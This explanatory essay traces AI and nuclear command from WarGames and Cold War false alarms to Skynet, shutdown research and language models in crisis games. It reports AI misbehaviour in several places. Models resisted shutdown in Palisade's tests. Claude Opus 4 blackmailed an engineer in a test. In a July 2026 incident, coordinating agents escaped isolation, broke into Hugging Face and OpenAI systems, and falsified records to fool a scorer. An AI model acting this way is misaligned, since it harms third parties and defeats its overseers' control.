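John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983) centres on a US Air Force plan to let a computer fire its nuclear missiles. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, combined that plan with a teenage hacker, a simulated attack and a game of noughts and crosses. Congress is now considering a ban on AI launch decisions that would outlaw such a plan.

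### The plot and its three claims

WarGames opens in a missile bunker, where two officers receive an order to launch. One refuses to turn his key until somebody confirms the order by telephone. The order is a drill, but 22 percent of the crews tested fail to launch, a figure invented for the film. An official called McKittrick therefore persuades the government to replace the men with WOPR, a computer that has spent years simulating wars.

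David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, uses his home computer to dial one number after another in a Californian town, looking for a games company. One connects him to WOPR. He works out the password left by its designer, Stephen Falken, chooses "Global Thermonuclear War" from a list of games, and attacks American cities as the Soviet Union. Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, mistake the simulated missiles on their screens for real ones. They discover their mistake, but WOPR keeps playing after Lightman hangs up because it is still trying to win. When the general in charge decides not to retaliate, WOPR starts searching for the launch codes itself. Lightman and Falken get it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that neither side can win. It then runs through its nuclear strategies, finds no winner and gives up.

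Lasker and Parkes make three independent claims: outsiders can get into military computers, people can mistake a simulation for reality, and nobody should automate the launch of nuclear weapons. For example, a simulated attack can reach the screens without a hacker, and a computer with authority to launch would be dangerous even if no outsider could reach it. The first claim is closest to the fear of misuse, although Lightman means no harm. The second is about error, and the third involves literal obedience, since WOPR keeps playing to win a game that nobody wants it to play.

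The plot also depends on McKittrick's reform. If the crews had still held the keys, Lightman's game could have caused a false alarm, but WOPR could not have launched missiles by itself.

### Test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A test scenario had entered the live warning display. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, so they followed the procedure for a real attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a top-secret memorandum, which Odom forwarded to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

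Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed that the warning satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no missiles. A conference of the command posts ruled out an attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes to rule out an attack. It also claims that the alarm inspired *WarGames*, but it dates the film to 1980, so it is not a strong authority on the subject.

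NORAD was testing software with a simulated attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the regular display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The plan had been to run the simulation on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a $16 million test centre separate from the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

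Brown had told Carter that a new rule about connecting the test computer made a repeat impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records two similar mistakes less than four months later. On 5 March 1980, a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. The next day, somebody set a switch wrongly at a satellite station in Australia, and test data went out as real. In the second case, officers had warned everyone involved three days in advance, which was much cheaper than building a test centre. Officers recognised both errors quickly, and no forces reacted.

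The most famous story about the alarm of 9 November 1979 is probably about the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. Gizmodo and the National Security Archive's 2012 account both date this to the November alarm, but that one came in the middle of the morning in Washington. The June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. and produced similar numbers. A later National Security Archive publication quotes Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, who listened to the conference call that night and found it "eerie".

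Odom had already received a call of his own at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon told him that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. A radar had in fact picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wonders how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

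### The faulty chip of June 1980

The June 1980 alarms came from test messages rather than a simulation. NORAD constantly sent these messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. They had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip apparently failed in the machine that prepared them, and random twos replaced some of the zeros. On 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles, then 200, and later 2,020.

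The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack. Bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines, as they were supposed to do even when a warning was doubtful, so that the bombers could escape if it was real. NORAD confirmed that there was no attack, and the Pentagon ended the emergency conference 32 minutes after the first false display. The same fault had caused a six-second alarm on 28 May, and it caused a 17-minute one on 6 June.

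Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Senate and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes. Officers disbelieved the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO, however, wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

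The senators' figures help explain why the officers stayed calm. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. None led to the highest level of conference, which would have included the president, so the officers had good reason to doubt the next warning.

That habit of doubt could delay the response to a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers, who seemed confused for a while after identifying the error, could have handled a real attack that followed.

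According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan raised a more serious objection. If the same false data had arrived during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test, nervous commanders might have launched the bombers. Officers had handled the false alarm well in peacetime, but this was weak evidence of how they would behave when they already expected war.

The Soviet Union might also have reacted to American precautions. After the November alarm, its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Brezhnev's worry was reasonable, though he may also have wanted propaganda. When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defence official could only hope that the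 Soviets had "as secure a system as we do".

### Petrov's judgment

Three years later, the Soviet system failed. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a bunker south of Moscow reported that satellites had detected an American missile launch, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The evidence for this false alarm is weaker than for the American ones, because it comes mainly from what Petrov and his former commander, General Yury Votintsev, said after the Cold War. There is no published Soviet record comparable to Brown's memoranda.

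Petrov said he expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. In 2013, he told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he knew nothing had happened, and that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Investigators eventually attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellite had registered as rocket flames.

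Petrov, who is often said to have saved the world, had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported the attack as real. Still, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, relations with Washington were terrible, and such a report from the duty officer would have made a bad decision more likely.

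Of the three best-known alarms, only the one in November 1979 involved a simulation. All three give some support to the case against automated launch, because people rejected a computer's warning. But the Americans had separate evidence from the sensors as well as good judgment, and a simple program could also have compared the sensors with the displays. NORAD later added automatic checks on its outgoing messages. An officer who sees only the faulty screen is a poor safeguard, however careful he is. Petrov's case is stronger evidence for human judgment, because he doubted an attack with only five missiles based on his understanding of what such an attack would be meant to achieve.

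### From Camp David to NSDD-145

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. At a White House meeting a few days later, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey answered a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

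The main source for this exchange is *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) takes the story from Kaplan's book, as do most later versions, so the retellings add little evidence. Reagan's biographer Lou Cannon had earlier described the president telling members of Congress the plot, which supports part of Kaplan's account.

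Vessey's answer would not have surprised Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. In 1967, Ware had warned that computers holding secrets would become vulnerable once many people could use them from distant terminals. He then led a Defense Department study that reached a similar conclusion in 1970. According to Kaplan, Lasker and Parkes asked Ware whether a boy could plausibly dial into NORAD's computer. Ware told them that the computer was supposed to be closed to outsiders, but some officers left a line open so they could work from home. Getting in through such a line would not have given anyone control of missiles, however, because real missiles still had crews.

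Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after his question. It set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications, and gave a leading role to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Members of Congress objected to an intelligence agency supervising civilian computers. In 1987, Congress gave responsibility for unclassified civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards instead.

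The film probably hastened the directive, but the government was already working on computer security. The Defense Department had opened a computer security centre at the National Security Agency in 1981, and by the summer of 1983 it was about to publish detailed standards for secure computers. Kaplan shows that Reagan's question got senior officials' attention, but it is much harder to know what they would have done without it.

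NSDD-145 dealt with spies, criminals and other intruders. It did not address whether a computer could launch nuclear weapons, or how NORAD should separate its tests from its warnings. It could not have prevented any of the three alarms, because none of them involved an intruder. The repairs to NORAD had come earlier, from Brown, the Air Force and Congress. They were incomplete, and in 1985 GAO reported that "the false events have not stopped".

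Reagan's officials had some reason to treat automated launch as less urgent than the open telephone lines that Ware described, because the United States had not replaced its launch crews. But the nuclear expert Bruce Blair, whom the National Security Archive cites, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when American war plans included launching missiles before the enemy's had landed. Under such a plan, people still decide whether to launch, but they have only minutes to find an error in the computer data.

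*The WarGames Scenario*, a 2008 study by the media scholar Stephanie Ricker Schulte, helps explain why intruders received so much attention. It argues that the film gave Americans a framework for their first public discussions of the internet. Journalists and politicians treated both the technology and its young users as rebellious teenagers who needed parental control, which made regulation seem like sensible guidance instead of government censorship. Schulte uses "internet" loosely, since Lightman dials WOPR directly by telephone, but her account fits what happened next. In the summer of the film's release, newspapers presented the 414s as real-life versions of Lightman. The 414s were a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

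One of the 414s, 17-year-old Neal Patrick, testified to a House subcommittee on 26 September 1983, less than a day after Petrov's alarm, which nobody in the room could have known about. New America notes that members of Congress watched clips of *WarGames* during hearings on hacking and later passed a law that eventually became the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They could question a teenage hacker and define hacking as a crime, but the risk of automated launch gave them no similar witness or offense.

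### What noughts and crosses proves

WOPR sums up what it has learned about nuclear war in the line "The only winning move is not to play." The first half of the lesson, which comes from noughts and crosses, is sound. A computer can follow every possible game to the end, which it cannot do in chess, and show that neither player can force a win. But a player can still win if the opponent chooses badly, and only 46,080 of the 255,168 possible games, or about 18 percent, are draws.

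The step from noughts and crosses to nuclear war is much weaker. In noughts and crosses, one player's loss is always the other's gain, so neither player loses anything in a draw. A nuclear war without a winner could kill most of the people in both countries. The two outcomes look alike on WOPR's screens, but only mutual destruction is a good reason not to play.

WOPR also tests its nuclear strategies separately, and those results might prove more than its games of noughts and crosses. But as in Wiener's war game, they depend on what its programmers told it and on what they counted as winning. In *Victory Is Possible* (1980), the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued that the United States should plan to win a nuclear war, and that combining defences with attacks on Soviet missiles might limit American deaths to about 20 million. A computer programmed with their estimates and their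 definition of victory might have identified a winner. Their plan is open to the serious objection that it relied on defences that did not exist, but playing noughts and crosses could not reveal that flaw.

The general claim that nobody can win a nuclear war also conflicts with history. In 1945, the United States used two nuclear weapons against Japan, which had none, and won the war. The claim is far more plausible when each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. That depends on submarines, bunkers and warning times, which have no equivalent in tic-tac-toe.

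A country can't refuse nuclear war as simply as a person can refuse a game of noughts and crosses, because it may face an enemy that already has nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union had learned that the computer WOPR would no longer launch under any circumstances, it might have been more tempted to attack, unless people had taken back the authority to respond.

Audiences had good reasons to accept the line anyway. Most had learned as children that noughts and crosses between careful players always ends in a draw, so they knew that half of the argument was true and were ready to trust the half about nuclear war. Badham then shows simulated wars running faster and faster on NORAD's giant screens, each ending without a winner. The conclusion also seems impartial because it comes from a machine that had been playing to win. Schulte's image of a teenaged technology suggests another reason. WOPR,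 which Falken named after his son, behaves like a child who learns a lesson from a game and stops playing.

Many viewers already believed the lesson of WarGames. In June 1982, up to a million people had marched in New York against the nuclear arms race. In a radio address that April, more than a year before he saw the film, Reagan had said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

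## The Terminator, Skynet and the incident of July 2026

James Cameron's *The Terminator* opened in October 1984, less than a year and a half after *WarGames*. Both films put a computer in charge of American nuclear weapons, but Cameron's computer, Skynet, starts the war on purpose.

### What the films say

The first film spends only a few lines on how this happened. Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from 2029, explains that Skynet was a defence network that people trusted to run everything. It became intelligent, decided that all humans were a threat, and chose extermination in a microsecond. Reese doesn't mention anyone trying to switch it off.

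*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives a fuller history. The military fits its stealth bombers with a new kind of computer, and the bombers fly without crews and with a perfect record. The government then hands strategic defence to Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, Skynet launches missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies in the United States, and three billion people die.

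The bombers are a small version of the list argument, because a perfect flying record is very little evidence that a computer should control nuclear weapons. The attempt to switch Skynet off matters more, because it makes the revolt easier to take seriously. Skynet attacks in the 1984 account because it regards people in general as a threat, but in the 1991 account it attacks when particular people really do threaten it.

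### One name for several fears

Journalists and officials have used "Skynet" and "Terminator" for things that have little in common. Britain has called its military communications satellites Skynet since 1969, before the first Terminator film.

The US National Security Agency had a programme called SKYNET, which searched phone records for people whose movements and calls resembled those of terrorists. According to NDTV, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, exposed it in 2015, and its targets included an Al Jazeera journalist. Reporters who cover militants have to travel to meet them, so their phone records can easily look suspicious. The danger was that the programme would misidentify people, not that it would rebel. Snowden also described MonsterMind, a programme that could have responded to cyberattacks automatically. That would have been closer to the film, but the public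 evidence for it is mainly his word.

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". According to an Associated Press article on WTOP, he meant weapons that could make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. He imagined a machine with "no conscience". Such a machine could do terrible harm while obeying its commander perfectly, so Selva's worry was about delegating decisions to machines rather than the kind of revolt in Cameron's plot.

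NDTV also connects Skynet with Replicator, a Pentagon programme that set out in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years. These expendable machines under human orders are much closer to the swarm in Munroe's cartoon than to Skynet. A Reddit user quoted in the Associated Press article also used the name for Lavender, Israeli software that ranks suspected militants. Readers who see "Skynet" in a headline therefore can't tell whether the story is about software that gives a wrong answer, a weapon that follows orders or a machine that rebels.

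### Hatred, consciousness and present harms

Many researchers dislike the comparison. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) complained that articles illustrated with the Terminator's face had confused the debate about advanced AI. He found that nearly all careful writers on the subject rejected the idea of hostile machines. They feared that an indifferent machine might harm people because its goal gave it no reason to spare them, much as Wiener had feared scores that omit what people want.

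Eden is right about the risk but only partly right about Skynet. He reasonably calls it malevolent, since its robots hunt down survivors without mercy. But Skynet launches its first strike in the 1991 film to stay switched on, which doesn't require hatred. A wish to destroy humanity also doesn't make a machine dangerous by itself. VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* describes ChaosGPT, which an anonymous programmer built to destroy humanity but which had neither Skynet's missiles nor its ability. It planned to manipulate people through Twitter, but it lost its account and achieved nothing.

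The films also imply that everything changes when Skynet becomes self-aware. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk quoted by NDTV, pointed out that a mouse can feel pain but cannot play chess, while Deep Blue beat a grandmaster and felt nothing. This is a reason to doubt the films' premise, because if intelligence does not require feeling, a machine could plan around an off switch without having any inner life.

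"Self-aware" can also mean, more modestly, that a model can tell when it is being tested. NDTV attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom the view that AI agents are conscious for all practical purposes, but it quotes him saying only that models can often tell a test from real use and sometimes behave differently because of it. A program could do this without feeling anything. The ability still matters for safety, because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them.

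A third objection is that Skynet draws attention away from harms that already exist. Curtin, in *Apocalypse Delayed*, a textbook chapter on the second film, gives the example of software that might recommend harsher criminal sentences for some racial groups. VICE also argues that people should worry more about the motives of those who build AI. But Curtin cites an American survey in which people worried about misinformation, hacking and lost jobs, so the films evidently haven't stopped people from worrying about more ordinary harms. And even if present harms deserve more attention than future ones, that doesn't make the future ones less likely.

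### Why almost any goal could be a reason to stay on

Defenders of the comparison can accept much of this and still argue that an AI might resist being switched off. Eden himself cites the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation may be a basic drive of advanced AI, and Bostrom, who thought it could emerge without anyone programming it.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver 100 parcels today, and its owner plans to switch it off at noon, when it will have delivered 40. If it blocks the switch, it can deliver all 100. Survival isn't part of the goal, but a robot that compares its plans by the number of parcels delivered will block the switch. The same reasoning applies to a machine that makes paperclips or proves theorems.

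A robot will resist being switched off only if it can foresee the shutdown, has goals that depend on what happens afterwards and has some way to stay on. Its designers can also give it a reason to allow the shutdown. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley showed mathematically that a machine that is uncertain about what people want can gain by letting them switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 90 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 10 percent chance of losing its owner 20.

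| What the robot does | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Disables the switch and goes ahead | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 |
| Leaves the switch to an owner who stops only bad plans | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Leaves it to an owner who also stops 30 percent of good plans | 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3 |

The robot does best by deferring to an owner with good judgement, but if it thinks the owner makes too many mistakes, it does better by disabling the switch. Uncertainty therefore protects people only as long as the robot also trusts their judgement.

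The argument also explains less of Cameron's plot than it seems to. If Skynet wanted to defend the United States, it had a reason to stop its operators from leaving the country undefended, but no reason to provoke an attack that would destroy it. Cameron has to assume that Skynet values its own survival more than its task, and nothing in the parcel example supports that assumption.

### The shutdown tests of 2025

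In May 2025 Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether real models would let people switch them off. Partway through a series of simple problems, the models learned that requesting the next one would run a script that shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later questions.

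NDTV reports that in 100 runs each, OpenAI's Codex-mini resisted shutdown 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once. With so few runs, o3's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percent, so these figures can't show whether Codex-mini was really more likely to resist than o3. In a later paper, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade tested more models and reported rates as high as 97 percent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* observes that most of their results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

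Critics objected that the instructions conflicted. A model that has to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown must fail at one of them, and it may treat the problems as the testers' priority. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority. Palisade replied that some models still resisted in its own tests after it clarified the instructions.

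Training may also explain the behaviour. Developers reward models for completing tasks despite obstacles, and a model could treat the shutdown script as another obstacle. VICE reports that Palisade's researchers call the tendency a "survival drive", but explains the phrase as a model trying to keep running so that it can finish its task, which is much weaker than a wish to live.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a more dramatic result in the same month. In one test, Claude Opus 4 read invented emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave it few other options, so the test showed that blackmail was possible but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

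*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions how much anyone can infer from such tests. It accepts that some leading systems appear to resist shutdown in some situations, but distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that future systems will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A model that bypasses a shutdown script to finish a maths problem might behave quite differently if it understood that lives were at stake. Resistance is also not always bad, since a hospital would not want a ventilator that switched off whenever anyone asked.

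The newest evidence on this question came from an accident in July 2026, when AI agents had to choose between continuing their own work and helping other agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a hidden answer, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and without internet access.

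The tests started on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a way to leave messages for one another. On 11 July they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had locked them out by 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

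People online called 22 July "Skynet Day". It was the day after OpenAI's announcement, when the news was spreading around the world, and the attack had ended more than a week earlier. Laurie Kellman and Lindsey Bahr of the Associated Press reported the name in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), which ABC7 published on 26 July.

The first reports described a single runaway machine. The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared* said that one of OpenAI's agents had escaped. But OpenAI (2026) blamed several models and called them "hyperfocused" on finding test solutions. A week later, Fortune (2026) suggested that the AI had not known it was hacking, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

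On 26 August, OpenAI and outside investigators published separate reports that corrected much of this. The outside report was by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

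More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew joined in. The attackers were at most 3 or 4 percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but most of the others never used the board and so didn't have the same opportunity.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers, a stranger motive than the early reports had suggested. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to obtain the flags by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would examine their method and fail them, so they looked for ways to fool it.

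In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These numbers are uncertain because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the motives and had no time to check its work carefully. They also could not rule out that the model, which had taken part in the attack, was deceiving them.

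The agents had misunderstood the test. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

But they did understand they were breaking the rules, contrary to Fortune's suggestion. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. A few refused to join, and one of them called it "clearly unethical". Another agent asked the board for permission to email a stranger and dropped the idea when a second agent objected. But the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

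Some agents also gave up their own chances by risking a crash or ending their runs early so that others could learn more about the scorer. One agent with a very large amount of computing time left hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive, although it was not a shutdown test, because the agents chose the risk themselves and some already thought they had failed. Many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside ended their runs, so there was no chance to see whether they would have resisted.

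### How far the comparison with Skynet holds

The agents acted without authority, as Skynet does when it turns on its operators. They also went beyond Hugging Face, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to a group of computers at OpenAI. Taking control of their maker's systems resembles revolt, but they did it to pass a test. WOPR is a closer match, because it looks for the launch codes only to win a game.

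Coordination is also a fair point of comparison. Agents gave one another assignments, shared discoveries and developed rules for working together. OpenAI believes they learned to cooperate during training on tasks in which it let them communicate. But they were much less united than Skynet. Some interfered with others' work, and some ignored requests to pause.

Neither August report describes any hatred of people. Greenblatt writes in his own summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they falsified parts of their records, they were usually trying to fool the scorer.

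There is no good evidence of self-awareness in the film's sense either. Agents gave themselves names, called themselves a "collective" and wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they found the message board, but these words are weak evidence of feeling because language models learn from text in which people constantly write such things. OpenAI traced the first message between agents to a training run on 12 May, and the behaviour developed over the following two months, unlike Skynet's sudden awakening at 2:14 a.m.

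The comparison is weakest on military command. The government gives Skynet control of the missiles, so it does not need to break into anything. OpenAI's agents controlled no weapons and had no authority over the computers they entered. The two cases therefore need different precautions. A law against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would prevent Skynet's war but would not have prevented the July 2026 attack. Better isolation of the test computers might have prevented that attack, but it would not stop a machine that already had permission to fire.

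### Warning, hype or security failure

Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, told his colleagues to remember the day as "the first true AI safety incident". In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also called it a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

HotNews.ro's *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?* reports that a suspicion spread online, particularly among some specialists in computing and security, that the attack was a publicity stunt. The suspicion is understandable, since a company that sells AI can benefit when people believe its models are extraordinarily powerful. But Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The outside investigators also analysed about 1,300 records of what individual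 agents had done, and took no payment from OpenAI. They did depend on OpenAI for their data, and Wijk and colleagues spent only six days on its premises. The investigators could therefore be mistaken about motives and numbers, but the evidence still makes a publicity stunt very unlikely.

The case for calling it a security failure is much stronger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. One of its teams had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant these discoveries were. OpenAI's software for monitoring agents' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before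 the break-in. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives this interpretation in its title.

OpenAI later found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same tests when it added the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT. The company measured this large improvement itself, and it might still not be enough when so many agents run at once. If 700 of 30,000 agents had joined the attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and a single agent started the main message board.

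Poor security only partly explains the incident, because it gave the agents an opportunity but no reason to take it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) as of security. The agents also got around a repair, which an ordinary software fault doesn't do. OpenAI had unknowingly erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected system in early July, and agents created a new one within about a day of the tests resuming.

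## Language models in simulated nuclear crises and the "95 percent" headlines

On 1 June 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, news sites reported a machine revolt that never happened. Their source was the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary of a talk at its London conference in May. In the talk, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that had killed its operator in a simulation. The Society corrected the summary on 2 June.

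### A thought experiment reported as a test

In Hamilton's story, the Air Force trained a drone to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving final permission for each strike. Because the training rewarded destroyed sites, the drone killed the operator who kept refusing permission. The trainers then made it lose points for killing the operator. According to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, Hamilton said the drone then destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

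In this story, literal obedience ends in revolt. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten missile sites are worth 10 points each and the operator would forbid four of the strikes.

| What the drone does | Points for every site | Same, minus 50 for killing the operator | Points only for approved sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator first | 100 | 50 | 0 |
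| Destroys the tower first | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The penalty stops one bad plan but leaves the next one just as attractive. Rewarding the drone only for approved strikes works much better because it then needs its operator, although a cleverer drone might try to fake the approval.

No such drone existed. In a correction quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the Society said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had described a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton told the Society, as Vice reported, "We've never run that experiment", and added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

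The claim that a test had taken place came from the Society and Hamilton, not from journalists. The Society wrote in its summary that "one simulated test saw" the drone attack, in a passage that Willison (2023) copied on the day the story spread, and Hamilton had talked about training the system as if he had been there. The reporters' mistake was to publish before asking the Air Force about the test. According to DailyAI, the Society had also put the passage under the joking heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", which led readers to expect a story about rogue AI. The story was news because a real system had supposedly found a plan to kill its operator, but a thought experiment can show only that a badly designed score would reward such a plan.

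### Payne's crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models lead invented nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

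The two states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more than five times as many nuclear warheads as Beta, but Beta has 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. On every turn, each model assesses the crisis and its opponent, predicts the opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action. The model uses the signal to state what it intends to do, but its action may be different. Both sides move at the same time, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

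The models choose their actions from a ladder of 30 steps. Payne gave each step a number but showed the models only the descriptions. Complete surrender is −95, a return to the pre-crisis positions is 0, all-out conventional war is 100, a limited nuclear strike is 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres is 1,000. The side that picks the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points wins outright; otherwise, the side ahead at the end wins.

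Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model picks a nuclear step, even just a warning, the program has a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising that action by one to three steps. The program identifies the increase as an accident only to that model.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in 12 games against the other models | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Games with "tactical use" of nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
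| Games with threats of a strategic strike, or worse | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games with full strategic war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

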